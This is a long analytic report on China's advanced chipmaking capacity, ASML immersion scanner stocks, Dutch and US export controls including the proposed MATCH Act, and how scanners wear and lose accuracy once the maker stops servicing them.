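Patel, Kourabi and colleagues at SemiAnalysis put SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, more than twice Nikkei's figure. They call their estimate conservative. Both figures could be right if Nikkei's sources counted the wafers SMIC made and SemiAnalysis counted the wafers SMIC's tools could make, since a new line takes months to reach full output. Otherwise, SemiAnalysis's figure is too high or Nikkei's is too low, and there isn't enough public evidence to tell which.

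The Swiss bank UBS puts the "combined capacity expansion of multiple 'advanced' fabs" in China at 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in 2025 and 50,000 to 60,000 or more in 2026. These figures are more likely to be the amounts added each year than total capacity. Tom's Hardware, which quotes the UBS note, gives 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month as China's existing capacity at 22nm/28nm and below, and infers that SMIC's 7nm lines must make considerably fewer.

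UBS says China aims for 150,000 to 160,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027, which supports that reading. If fabs added 80,000 to 110,000 in 2025 and 2026 combined, those additions alone would cover at least half the target. If the total were only 50,000 to 60,000 at the end of 2026, fabs would have to nearly triple it in a year. Either way, the UBS category includes 28nm and 14nm chips, so the figure can't be compared directly with Nikkei's.

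| Estimate or target | What it covers | Wafers a month | Scanners needed at 40 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikkei, early 2026 | 7nm and 5nm output | under 20,000 | under 7 |
| SemiAnalysis, end of 2025 | SMIC, 7nm and below | 45,000 | 15 |
| SemiAnalysis, 2026 | SMIC, 7nm and below | 60,000 | 20 |
| SemiAnalysis, 2027 | SMIC, 7nm and below | 80,000 | 27 |
| Nikkei, target for 2027–28 | 7nm and 5nm output | 100,000 | 33 |
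| UBS, target for end of 2027 | 22nm/28nm and below | 150,000–160,000 | 53 at most |
| Nikkei, target for 2030 | leading-edge output | 600,000 | 200 |

Hua Hong would add little to these totals at first. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* mentions several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, which two or three scanners could handle.

About 50 scanners would be enough to meet every advanced-wafer production target up to 2028, and China bought more than 50 in each of the last two years. SMIC probably has enough already. Patel, Ahmad and Xie heard in 2023 that it had well over 30 advanced immersion scanners from ASML, with many more on order.

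### How many of the chips work

Wafer counts say nothing about how many chips on each wafer work. The usual measure is defect density, the average number of fatal flaws per square centimetre. In the simplest model, flaws fall at random and one is enough to kill a chip:

yield = e^(−A × D)

A is the chip's area in square centimetres and D is the number of defects per square centimetre. Patel, Ahmad and Xie heard from sources in China in 2023 that D was about 0.14 on SMIC's N+2 process, roughly twice that of TSMC's N5 and N6 processes. They treated this as hearsay, but cited as support the clean-looking transistors in photographs of the chip and the small variation in its performance between phones.

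| Chip | Area | Yield at D = 0.14 | Yield at D = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processor (assumed size) | 120 mm² | 85% | 92% |
| Each logic die in Huawei's Ascend 950 | about 400 mm² | 57% | 76% |
| Each logic die in Huawei's Ascend 910C | about 665 mm² | 39% | 63% |

Ascend is Huawei's line of AI chips, each of which has two logic dies, or separate pieces of silicon. The table helps to explain why SemiAnalysis called SMIC's yield good in 2023, when discussing a phone processor, and poor in 2025, when discussing Ascend. The same process can have a good yield for small dies and a poor yield for large ones. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably moved to smaller dies for this reason.

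The American Enterprise Institute puts yields on SMIC's 5nm-class process as low as 20 percent but doesn't give a chip size. That yield would imply a defect density of 0.40 per cm² for a 400 mm² die, about three times the 2023 figure for N+2, or 1.3 per cm² for a 120 mm² phone processor, which would indicate a very immature process. Even at a low defect density, some chips are too slow or use too much power to sell, and SMIC doesn't publish how many it loses that way.

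TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concluded in March that N+3 would not be viable for data-centre AI chips, because yields would be too low on dies much larger than a phone processor's. Epoch AI has since estimated that Huawei will make about 1.07 million Ascend 950 chips this year using N+3 dies. Those dies are smaller than the 910C's, and Huawei can accept yields that a commercial foundry's customers would refuse. The experts quoted in Stokel-Walker's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* (2026) argue that larger dies, lower yields and higher costs make more advanced processes unlikely to be profitable.

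Improving yield can substitute for adding scanners. Halving the defect density from 0.14 to 0.07 per cm² would give 60 percent more working 665 mm² dies from the same wafers, the same gain as adding 60 percent more scanners. This requires no imported lithography machines, but it may take years of work on etching, deposition and cleaning.

AI chips need few wafers, even at poor yields. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, or 3 million logic dies. A 300 mm wafer holds about 143 dies of 400 mm², so at a 20 percent yield Huawei would need about 105,000 wafers a year, or 8,700 a month, which three scanners could print. The 910C's larger dies would raise the number slightly, but some of them came from a stockpile TSMC had already made.

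### What limits output now

Chinese fabs stockpiled scanners years ahead of need, and shortages of other things now limit their output. Normally, lithography "sets the ceiling on what a fab can make", as @lithos_graphein writes. Scanners are usually a fab's most expensive machines, so fabs buy just enough of them and keep some slack in everything else.

Output also depends on etching, deposition and measuring tools. Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, told analysts that the company had bought some key equipment early while "the supporting equipment may not be purchased yet", so some tools might not go into production lines in 2026. He didn't name the tools, but scanners would fit well with his description of key equipment bought early. Multipatterning adds to the difficulty because every spacer layer needs extra rounds of deposition and etching.

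SMIC is expanding nonetheless. Zhao expected it to add about 40,000 wafers a month of 300 mm capacity during 2026 across all its processes, and AnySilicon reports that it added 8,000 in the second quarter. If all 40,000 were 7nm-class, they would require 13 scanners. Clean-room space looks like less of a problem, since Patel, Kourabi and colleagues describe huge new clean rooms under construction for Huawei's network of fabs. They also cite reports that those fabs could together out-produce SMIC by 2026, though Tom's Hardware says the Huawei-linked fabs it names are still building pilot lines.

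Analysts disagree about whether logic wafers are the main shortage. SemiAnalysis argued in 2025 that the main shortage was high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because Huawei needed at most 20,000 wafers a month from SMIC and China had too little HBM to go with the processors. Epoch AI also thinks HBM is the main constraint on Huawei's output and will remain so until about 2028. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, argue instead that SMIC's limited 7nm-class capacity is the immediate constraint on China's effort to replace Nvidia.

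Part of the disagreement is about which company's chips are being considered. Huawei probably gets priority for SMIC's wafers and runs out of memory before logic. A smaller designer may have secured memory but still be unable to get wafers. Huawei has also started making half of this year's Ascend chips, about 750,000, with ordinary memory instead of HBM, which eases the memory shortage and increases demand for logic.

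Neither position implies a shortage of scanners. SMIC could have dozens of spare scanners and still be badly short of 7nm-class wafers if it lacked the etching and deposition tools to use them. An individual fab could still be short of scanners if another company or a foreign owner has the machines it needs. Nobody outside China can rule that out, because there is no public breakdown of the fleet by owner.

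### When scanners would become the limit

Scanner demand could rise by 2030, because China plans to expand memory and advanced logic at the same time. Epoch AI cites estimates that China's total DRAM capacity could reach 1.4 million wafers a month by the end of that year. At 20 passes per wafer, that would require 28 million passes a month, or 233 scanners. Making Nikkei's figure of 600,000 advanced wafers a month would require another 210 scanners on N+3 or 250 on N+4.

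If flash memory and 28nm logic still need 35 scanners, the total comes to between 480 and 520. China has 343 now, so it would need 135 to 175 more, plus a few dozen if the foreign-owned plants keep theirs for other work.

CXMT and SMIC may both fall short of their plans, which would require CXMT to more than triple its output and SMIC to expand its 7nm-class capacity more than tenfold. If each company achieved half its plan, China would need about 260 scanners, including those for the flash and 28nm lines. The existing machines would be enough as long as they kept running at their present speed and accuracy.

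## What may ASML sell, service and upgrade in China, and what would the proposed US law change?

ASML cannot sell China its EUV machines, and in practice it can no longer sell its more accurate immersion scanners there either. It can still sell the 1980i to some Chinese fabs that make older chips, and it still maintains the scanners already in the country. It needs Dutch licences for those sales and, since September 2024, for the spare parts and software updates used in maintenance. US law has little direct effect on these machines at present, because the US exempts equipment shipped from countries with similar controls. The MATCH Act would end that exemption for any ally whose rules were weaker than US rules. As of early December 2026 it is not law, but congressional leaders have agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill.

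### The rules from 2022 to today

The first US rule to affect immersion scanners in China, issued by the Commerce Department on 7 October 2022, barred "US persons" (citizens, permanent residents and American companies) from helping certain Chinese fabs without a licence, whoever had made the equipment. It covered fabs making logic chips at 16/14 nm or below, DRAM at 18 nm or below, or flash memory with 128 layers or more. Help included shipping and servicing, so a Dutch engineer could still repair a scanner at SMIC but an American colleague could not. ASML told its American staff to stop supporting all customers in China. The rule also required a US licence for any American-made item sent to those fabs, including spare parts.

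A year later the department lifted the ban on individual Americans who work for companies based in allied countries, including the Netherlands, but kept it on American companies. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, the large US toolmakers, therefore cannot service an advanced Chinese fab without a licence, while ASML and the Japanese toolmakers can. Much of the support for the MATCH Act comes from this difference.

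The Dutch licence requirement for immersion scanners took effect on 1 September 2023. It covers scanners that can print features of 45 nm or smaller and have a single-machine overlay of 1.50 nm or better. The 2000i needs a licence because its overlay is 1.4 nm, but the 1980i, at 1.6 nm, does not. The requirement applies to every customer outside the European Union, whatever chips it makes, and also covers the software and technical information specific to these scanners. ASML said it could ship existing orders until the end of 2023 but was unlikely to get licences for Chinese customers after that. Just before the end of the year, the Dutch government partly revoked a licence for the 2050i and 2100i, which affected a few customers in China.

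The US rule of 17 October 2023 covered the next tier down, scanners with a single-machine overlay between 1.50 and 2.40 nm (the 1970i and 1980i). It applied only to fabs making advanced chips, so a Chinese 28nm plant could keep buying them. The rule reached machines built in the Netherlands by lowering the amount of controlled American content that brings a foreign product under US law. For most goods bound for China, the threshold is 25 percent of the product's value, or about €16 million of controlled American parts in a €65 million scanner. The rule cut the threshold to zero for these scanners if they were going to an advanced fab, so a single controlled part meant ASML needed a US licence. The zero threshold would not apply if the country shipping the machine had put it on its own control list.

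In September 2024, the Dutch government extended its own licence requirement to scanners with overlay of up to 2.40 nm. Since then, ASML has applied to The Hague instead of Washington for licences to export the 1970i and 1980i. The change widened the requirement, because sales to 28nm fabs that had needed no US licence now needed a Dutch one. The Dutch have continued to approve some of those sales, as Ball told Congress in 2025. Also in September 2024, the government began to require licences for the spare parts and software updates of controlled scanners.

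Some immersion scanners still fall outside both countries' limits. ASML lists a single-machine overlay of 2.5 nm for the 1965Ci, just above the 2.40 nm cut-off.

On 2 December 2024 the US extended its export controls to foreign-made chip equipment produced with American technology, or containing chips produced with it, when that equipment was going to China or to particular Chinese fabs. It also added 140 entities to its Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive goods covered by US export rules. But the US exempted equipment shipped from about 30 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, from the extended controls, so a scanner leaving the Netherlands still needs only Dutch permission.

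Later changes have mattered less for scanners. In April 2025 the Dutch began requiring export licences for more types of measuring and inspection equipment. In September 2025 the US extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones, then suspended the change in November for a year as part of a trade truce with China. The US also withdrew Samsung and SK Hynix's standing permission to bring American equipment into their Chinese plants, and replaced it with annual licences.

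### Whether the Dutch let the service licences lapse

In August 2024 Bloomberg reported that the Dutch government would probably not renew some of ASML's licences to service machines and supply parts in China when they expired at the end of that year. If the government had renewed none of the licences, ASML's support for its most capable scanners in China would largely have ended in January 2025.

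No general refusal seems to have followed. Reports during 2026 agree that ASML still does basic maintenance, but the upgrades it may install are limited. The Dutch prime minister's opposition to the MATCH Act's servicing clause also suggests that servicing continues. *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the clause would cut off repairs, software updates and training for machines already in Chinese factories. He would have little reason to fight it if his own government had already stopped that work. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* also treats the clause as the critical part of the bill.

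This evidence cannot rule out refusals for particular fabs. The Dutch government does not comment on individual licences, and it could have refused applications to supply parts to SMIC's 7nm-class plants while approving them for a memory maker.

The Dutch system also controls servicing indirectly, by licensing goods, software and technical information rather than engineers' time. An engineer may not need a new licence to recalibrate a stage with tools and software already on site, but does need one to install a replacement sensor shipped from the Netherlands. The longer a machine runs, the more of its maintenance requires such replacement parts.

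Upgrades are more sensitive than repairs because they make the machine better than it was when sold. A software update might fix a fault, or it might correct lens distortion more finely and so improve overlay. The 1980i's single-machine overlay is only 0.1 nm short of the limit for the stricter category, so a modest upgrade could turn a scanner that the Dutch government will sometimes license into one that it won't. The government therefore has good reason to look closely at upgrades, even for fabs it allows to buy the machine. A fab that bought 1980i scanners rated at 275 wafers per hour cannot count on ASML raising their speed by 20 percent, to 330.

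The table shows what ASML may do for Chinese-owned fabs in December 2026.

| Activity | 2000i, 2050i, 2100i | 1970i, 1980i | 1965Ci and others with overlay above 2.40 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell a new scanner | Dutch licence, in practice unavailable since 2024 | Dutch licence, available to some fabs making older chips | No licence for the model |
| Supply spare parts | Dutch licence | Dutch licence | No licence for the model |
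| Repair and calibrate on site | Yes, but parts and software need licences | Yes, but parts and software need licences | Yes |
| Supply software updates | Dutch licence | Dutch licence | No licence for the model |
| Install speed or overlay upgrades | Limited | Limited | Unclear |
| Ship parts from the US to an advanced fab | US licence | US licence | US licence |

### What the MATCH Act would ban

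Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the House version, H.R. 8170, on 2 April 2026 with ten co-sponsors from both parties (U.S. House of Representatives, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act*, 2026). On 13 April Pete Ricketts, a Republican, introduced a Senate counterpart, S. 4281, with another Republican, Jim Risch, and two Democrats, Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer (U.S. Senate, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act*, 2026).

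Both bills restrict some machines everywhere in China and all equipment at certain fabs.

The countrywide controls would cover equipment that China cannot make in volume to the standard of the market leader. Officials would draw up the list, but both texts put every immersion scanner on it from the start, and the House version adds "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". That wording would close the gap that the 1965Ci now passes through. The ban would also end Dutch approvals of the 1980i for 28nm plants, since it has no exception for older chips. The Office of Rep. Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* confirms that this is deliberate. The only exemption is for existing fabs owned by companies based outside China, such as Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC.

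"Covered facilities" would lose access to any item that US law can reach, from etching machines to replacement valves, and not just to the listed equipment. These facilities are Chinese fabs making advanced chips, plus every plant belonging to five companies: SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei and Hua Hong. The operative clauses name only Huawei and Hua Hong and cover the other three by citing a 2022 law that keeps those companies' chips out of US government purchases. Chinese makers of chip equipment are covered too, as are companies with a joint venture or a research agreement with any of these firms. The House version would also cover plants that one of them used to own.

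Both bills define servicing broadly, to include installation, calibration, repair, testing, software updates, training, troubleshooting and sharing good maintenance practice, in person or remotely. An ASML engineer in the Netherlands who helped a SMIC technician with a fault by telephone would therefore be servicing the machine. The Dutch system, by contrast, mostly covers physical shipments of parts.

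The House bill would block servicing in two ways. Its countrywide controls cover the sale and servicing of listed equipment, so they would apply to immersion scanners in any Chinese-owned fab, including those outside the five companies. If about 40 of the 343 machines are in foreign-owned plants, these controls would cover roughly 300. A separate clause covers the servicing of every kind of tool in a covered facility. In both cases ASML would need a US licence, which officials would have to refuse.

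### The 150 days, and how the two texts differ

The bans on foreign equipment would follow a period of negotiation with allies, which both bills would require the US government to begin as soon as the law takes effect. Within 150 days, the government would have to publish its own rules for American equipment and report to Congress which supplier countries had adopted equivalent controls. It would have to apply US controls to exports from any supplier country that had not. Officials could extend the 150-day deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking real steps towards compliance.

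An ally that adopted the controls later could become exempt from the US ones, and the US could reimpose them if that ally then relaxed its rules.

The House and Senate bills differ in how they treat an ally that complies when another does not. If the Netherlands adopted every control but Japan missed the deadline, the House text would require the US to impose licences for all servicing at covered facilities, whoever made the equipment. ASML would then need American permission because of Japan's delay, although the US government could exempt Dutch exports from the rules. The Senate text avoids this problem by assessing each country separately and applying its servicing clause only to equipment under the jurisdiction of the ally that failed to comply.

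The Senate version also makes it easier for a reluctant administration to hold off on applying controls to an ally. Officials would first have to certify that diplomacy had run its course and that further delay would materially harm national security. If they thought talks could still succeed, they could not truthfully sign either of the bill's two certificates, and the bill does not specify what would happen then. The House version requires only a list of the countries that have not complied.

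The Senate bill could be stricter than the House bill on US content. The House bill covers foreign products that contain any *controlled* American content, while the Senate bill omits the word "controlled", so an ordinary American screw might be enough for a product to be covered. This probably makes no difference for a scanner, because both bills also cover products based on the chips they contain.

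| | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | Baumgartner's amendment, 16 June | Compromise reported in December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 | 150 days |
| Policy on sales licences | Denial | Denial | Presumption of denial | Not reported |
| Servicing at covered facilities | US licence, policy of denial | US licence, policy of denial, only for equipment from allies that have not aligned | US licence, no set policy | US permission |
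| Expiry | After 5 years | None | After 5 years | Not reported |

Officials refuse applications under a policy of denial, whereas under a presumption of denial they refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise.

### From committee to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, according to its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). *MATCH Act*, on the bill tracker wtfvote.us, gives the vote as 36 to 8. The committee had already softened the bill. Tom's Hardware reports that the revision narrowed the controls on some etching tools but kept the immersion ban, the five named companies and the 150-day deadline. The revision also kept licensing requirements for servicing, according to *U.S. lawmakers scale back bill targeting Chinese chipmaking* (allmind.ai).

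Few bills pass both chambers on their own, so the sponsors looked for a larger bill to carry the MATCH Act. Congress has passed the National Defense Authorization Act, or NDAA, every year for more than half a century. In June Baumgartner offered a rewritten MATCH Act as an amendment to the House version of the NDAA (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). It was milder than his original, giving allies 240 days instead of 150 and requiring a licence for servicing without instructing officials to refuse it. However, a later clause requires officials to certify that they review servicing applications "under the same standard". The clause before it sets a presumption of denial for exports, so someone could argue that the presumption applies to servicing as well.

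The House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July (ExchangeMonitor, *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached*, 2026). The Senate leaders' package of amendments was set to include the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report reproduced by the Office of Senator Jim Banks. Of the two chip bills, the AI Overwatch Act would restrict sales of Nvidia's better processors to China, and the Chip Security Act would require exporters to track such chips abroad. The same report noted strong opposition from the technology industry. China's government called the plan a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

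Semafor reported in August that the White House also opposed the three bills. That month, three conservative groups wrote to House leaders to demand that the final defence bill include them.

Tim Scott chairs the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. He backed the measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval needed from the negotiators, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), which expected the package to be released within days. Both chambers must still pass the combined bill, and the president must sign it.

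The negotiators changed the servicing clause again, so that ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing an outright ban. The original bill also required a licence, but told officials to refuse it. If the final text leaves that instruction out, the Commerce Department could approve routine repairs at a 28nm fab and refuse them at SMIC's 7nm-class lines, or it could refuse nearly everything. A later administration could reverse either policy without going back to Congress. This discretion would undo part of what Tom's Hardware calls the bill's biggest change, moving decisions from the executive to Congress.

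If the president signed the bill in the last third of December, the 150 days would end in late May 2027. Until then the Dutch rules would continue to apply, and Chinese fabs could order spare parts and, where the Dutch allowed it, more 1980i scanners. The extension clause in the original House text addresses this possibility by requiring officials to report what they have done to prevent stockpiling.

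### How US law could reach a Dutch machine

ASML designs and assembles its scanners in the Netherlands, ships them under Dutch licences and often services them with Dutch engineers. US law could apply to the scanners in several ways, and the bills use nearly all of these.

The simplest way to bring a scanner under US rules is through its American content. As the October 2023 rule showed, when the threshold for that content is zero, any scanner containing a controlled American part falls under them. Both bills would apply a zero threshold to every item going to a covered facility.

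Another route is the foreign direct product rule, which applies US law to products made with American software or technology, or in a plant whose main equipment came from such technology. The US used it in 2020 to stop TSMC making chips for Huawei. A version in both bills covers any product containing a chip presumably designed or made with American tools. Nearly every modern chip fits, because designers almost everywhere use American software and most fabs use American equipment. A scanner contains thousands of chips, so no realistic redesign would take it outside the rule. In their announcement of the bill, Senate Democrats present the rule as the way to reach foreign equipment if allies do not act in time.

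The US can also withhold components, which does not require claiming authority over Dutch exports. The ASML subsidiary Cymer makes the lasers for ASML's immersion scanners in San Diego. Lasers shipped from there to the Netherlands are ordinary American exports, so Washington could make their sale conditional on the finished scanners not going to China. Both bills allow officials to control machines by restricting the end use of "essential components". Baumgartner's June amendment names deep ultraviolet light sources, optics and lasers among the components for officials to review. Zeiss makes the lenses in Germany, however, so a US rule on those would again have to apply to a foreign product.

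US export rules are harder to apply to servicing than to sales. If a Dutch engineer in Shanghai uses a Dutch part to repair a 1980i that ASML delivered legally in 2021, the only American link is whatever US technology or content the machine contained when it left the factory. Under the bills, that link would be enough for US rules to cover the repair. Baumgartner's amendment also suggests using General Prohibition 10 of the US export rules, which forbids anyone to service an item covered by those rules while knowing that someone has broken the rules with it. That would suit a scanner that a fab bought for 28nm chips and then used for 7nm-class ones in breach of its licence, but it would be a poor basis for restricting service on machines that were delivered legally and have not been moved.

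ASML would probably comply whether or not the Dutch accepted the argument, because its factories, staff and major customers in the US expose it to American penalties. Baumgartner's amendment would have the Commerce Department write to the chief executives of foreign equipment makers to set out their obligations and the penalties.

### The Dutch objection and the sponsors' answer

The Dutch government lobbied against the bill in June and publicly rejected it in November. It told Politico that the bill's reach over ASML's sales was unacceptable between partners, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (IO+, 2026) reports that the government objected on grounds of economic risk and sovereignty, arguing that the Netherlands must decide its own export controls even when it shares America's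 aims. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the draft "disproportionate and unacceptable" on 27 November and said he would raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Netherlands at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), and several ministers raised the bill with Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, who had joined by video. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", that European controls were effective and that there was no leakage. Germany has its own stake because Zeiss and the laser maker Trumpf are key ASML suppliers.

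IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. ASML expects about a fifth of its revenue this year to come from China, so $9 billion seems close to all its revenue there. A law that let routine servicing and sales of dry scanners to other Chinese fabs continue would cost ASML much less.

The sponsors reply that the bill treats American and allied companies alike. Senate Democrats argue that uniform controls serve the allies' collective security, and that the present gap lets foreign suppliers sell what American ones cannot. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in the committee's announcement that China could not make its own advanced chips without this equipment and probably would not be able to for years. The bills address sovereignty by giving allies 150 days to adopt equivalent rules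 and so keep control of their own licensing. The Senate text describes a negotiated agreement as the best and most sustainable path.

Šefčovič's claim that there is no leakage may well be true of machines that go where their licences say, but the American complaint is about the licences themselves. A 1980i approved for a 28nm fab can also print 7nm-class chips. On that point the Americans have the stronger case, because about 110 of the 1980i scanners in China seem to have arrived after the Dutch began to license them. The offer of 150 days does not meet the Dutch objection. Under the bills as introduced, the licences would have to be refused, and the Netherlands could choose only whether its own officials or American ones did so.

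## What happens to a scanner when its maker stops servicing it?

An immersion scanner that lost ASML's support would probably keep printing for months, perhaps more than a year. It would lose accuracy before it stopped, so it could drop out of 7nm-class production and still print 28nm chips. The best-documented wear is in the laser, whose main modules last about a year in a busy scanner. If China's fleet of 343 scanners shrank by 10 percent a year, about 203 would remain after five years, and at 20 percent a year, about 112 would remain. Both rates are assumptions, because nobody has published a measured loss rate for immersion scanners without service.

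### The laser

The scanner's 193 nm light comes from a separate laser that produces up to 6,000 pulses a second. It makes each pulse by firing an electric discharge through a mixture of argon, fluorine and neon. ASML's subsidiary Cymer and the Japanese firm Gigaphoton make most of these lasers.

Suppliers give the life of laser parts in pulses, so the first step is to work out how many pulses a scanner uses in a month. Assume that a 1980i spends half of each wafer's 13.1 seconds exposing it, and that it makes 120,000 passes a month, the middle case for a busy fab:

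13.1 × 0.5 × 6,000 ≈ 39,000 pulses per pass; 39,000 × 120,000 ≈ 4.7 billion pulses a month.

Test wafers and reprints bring the total to about 5 billion. If exposure took up only a third of the time, the total would be about 3.3 billion and every part would last 50% longer.

| Laser part or service | Rated life, pulses | Time at 5 billion pulses a month |
|---|---|---|
| Gas fill, older Cymer lasers | 100 million | 15 hours |
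| Gas fill, Cymer XLR series | 2 billion | 12 days |
| Cymer service interval before 2017 | 30 billion | 6 months |
| Cymer service interval after a 2017 upgrade | 40 billion | 8 months |
| Gigaphoton chamber, before and after 2018 | 60 billion, then 70 billion | 12, then 14 months |
| Gigaphoton line-narrowing module, before and after 2018 | 60 billion, then 110 billion | 12, then 22 months |

The gas figures come from Silicon Semiconductor. Laser Focus World's *Cymer light source upgrade is redesigned with novel materials and coatings* (2017) gives the 40-billion-pulse figure and reports it as a one-third increase, which implies 30 billion for the older parts. The Gigaphoton figures come from *Next-generation ArF laser technologies for multiple-patterning immersion lithography supporting leading edge processes* (2018).

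Photonics Media's *Argon Fluoride Light Source* (2020) reports that Cymer's later XLR 960ix laser lets high-volume fabs run for a year between scheduled maintenance. At 5 billion pulses a month, that is 60 billion pulses, about the life of Gigaphoton's chambers. This is consistent with the arithmetic above.

The laser's discharge takes place in a chamber. The chamber's electrodes wear away a little with every pulse, so the laser needs more and more voltage to produce the same energy, and eventually it can't produce enough. A fab might first notice this on the layers that need the most light, which the scanner would have to print more slowly. After that, the scanner would stop until somebody fitted a new chamber.

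The line-narrowing module restricts the light to a tiny range of wavelengths because the lens focuses each wavelength at a slightly different height, so a wider range blurs the image. In the standard Gigaphoton laser, 95 percent of the energy falls within 300 femtometres (0.0003 nm), and the 2018 model can narrow that to 200. A fab with a worn module might keep its scanner running but print lines of the wrong width.

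Parts can outlast these lifetimes. Silicon Semiconductor's *ASML subsidiary extends lifetime of optics inside giant lithography tools* reports that Cymer had upgraded more than 400 older lasers within a year, and that most were outlasting their target intervals. Cymer said the longer interval let each scanner expose thousands of extra wafers a year. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, half a service visit fewer each year saves about 12 hours of production, so one visit takes a day or more. The work itself is short, so a fab's main loss would be the supply of modules.

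Each laser has two chambers, so a busy scanner needs about two new chambers a year. By the middle estimates, China's memory, 28nm and 7nm-class lines keep about 105 scanners busy, excluding foreign-owned plants. Those scanners would use roughly 210 chambers and 60 to 105 line-narrowing modules a year. A fab can store modules, and a company that bought scanners years ahead of need could conceivably stockpile that many.

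### Water, stages, sensors and lens

ASML does not publish lifetimes for the other parts of the scanner, so the table lists only what goes wrong with them and what the fab would notice first.

| Part | What wears or drifts | Replacement interval | Who makes the replacement | First effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser chambers | Electrodes | 12–14 months | Cymer, Gigaphoton | Slower running, then downtime |
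| Line-narrowing module | Optics | 12–22 months | Cymer, Gigaphoton | Wrong line widths |
| Immersion hood | Deposits, worn surfaces | Not published | ASML | Defects, then slower running |
| Wafer tables | Worn pins, trapped particles | Not published | ASML | Worse focus and overlay |
| Stages | Motors, hoses, electronics | Not published | ASML and its suppliers | Downtime |
| Sensors | Drift, contamination | Not published | ASML | Worse overlay |
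| Lens | Glass, correcting motors | Not published, probably many years | Zeiss | Worse overlay and line widths |

The immersion hood surrounds the bottom of the lens and holds water between it and the moving wafer, which is hard to do without trapping air. Raaijmakers (2026) writes in *Precision makes headlines, productivity wins markets* that the first wafers from ASML's immersion prototypes had more than 30,000 defects, and that one of the company's remedies was a curtain of carbon dioxide around the water. Bubbles form more easily as the wafer moves faster, and droplets left on the wafer spoil its alignment. A fab with a worn or dirty hood could therefore recover some quality by slowing the scanner down. Running at 250 wafers per hour instead of the rated 275 would reduce throughput by about 9 percent.

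Each wafer table holds its wafer on an array of tiny pins. A scanner that makes 120,000 passes a month clamps a wafer about 60,000 times a month on each of its two tables, or more than 700,000 times a year. A particle on a pin lifts the wafer slightly, which puts that spot out of focus and can also shift the pattern sideways. According to ASML, the 1980Di cleans such spots automatically. Cleaning removes particles, but a table with worn pins needs replacing.

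The stages float on magnetic fields, so their main moving parts hardly touch anything. Their motors, cooling hoses and electronics can still fail, and the scanner cannot print if a stage stops working.

A scanner uses a sensor to track lens heating and correct for it. If that sensor drifts, the scanner makes the wrong corrections, even though nothing may appear broken. Ultraviolet light also changes the lens glass very slowly. Small motors that shift the lens elements can compensate until they reach the end of their range, after which the lens would need to go back to Zeiss in Germany.

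### Why accuracy goes first

A scanner's overlay accuracy depends on an up-to-date record of its errors. To match machines, engineers have each scanner print over a reference wafer with a known grid of marks. Software compares the new marks with the reference marks and calculates corrections for the stages and lens. Once every scanner in the fab prints to the same grid, a wafer can move between them with little loss of accuracy. As parts age, the record goes out of date and someone has to redo the measurement.

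This takes reference wafers, ASML's calibration software and detailed data about the particular machine. Raaijmakers says machine matching requires years of calibration, process control and software work, and gives this as one reason Nikon has never taken much of ASML's market. A fab can measure overlay on its own wafers, but it may not be able to tell what inside the scanner caused an error. @lithos_graphein, a lithography engineer with 30 years' experience, writes that the machines generate data that even the fabs running them cannot see.

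Overlay depends partly on software. *Lithography*, an earlier article by the same engineer, Lithos Graphien, published by ChinaTalk in 2024, suggested that ASML could comply with tighter export rules by sending out a software update that worsened its best scanners' overlay to 2.5 nm, and could later restore it with a second update. It said that many of the improvements between models had come from better correction software or from taking more measurements.

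The amount of drift a 1980i can tolerate depends on the process. Its error starts at 1.6 nm on a single machine and 2.5 nm between machines. If the error from drift is independent of this starting error, the two combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. The limit on the scanner's error is 2.5 nm for cuts at a 40 nm pitch, the tightest on SMIC's N+2 process. A 28nm process has a wire pitch of about 90 nm, so the same proportion of the pitch, 6 percent, allows about 5.4 nm.

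| Extra drift | Overlay on one machine | Overlay between machines | What the scanner can still print |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 nm | 2.5 nm | All N+2 layers |
| 1.5 nm | 2.2 nm | 2.9 nm | Tight N+2 cuts, if each wafer stays on one scanner |
| 3 nm | 3.4 nm | 3.9 nm | Looser N+2 layers, all 28nm layers |
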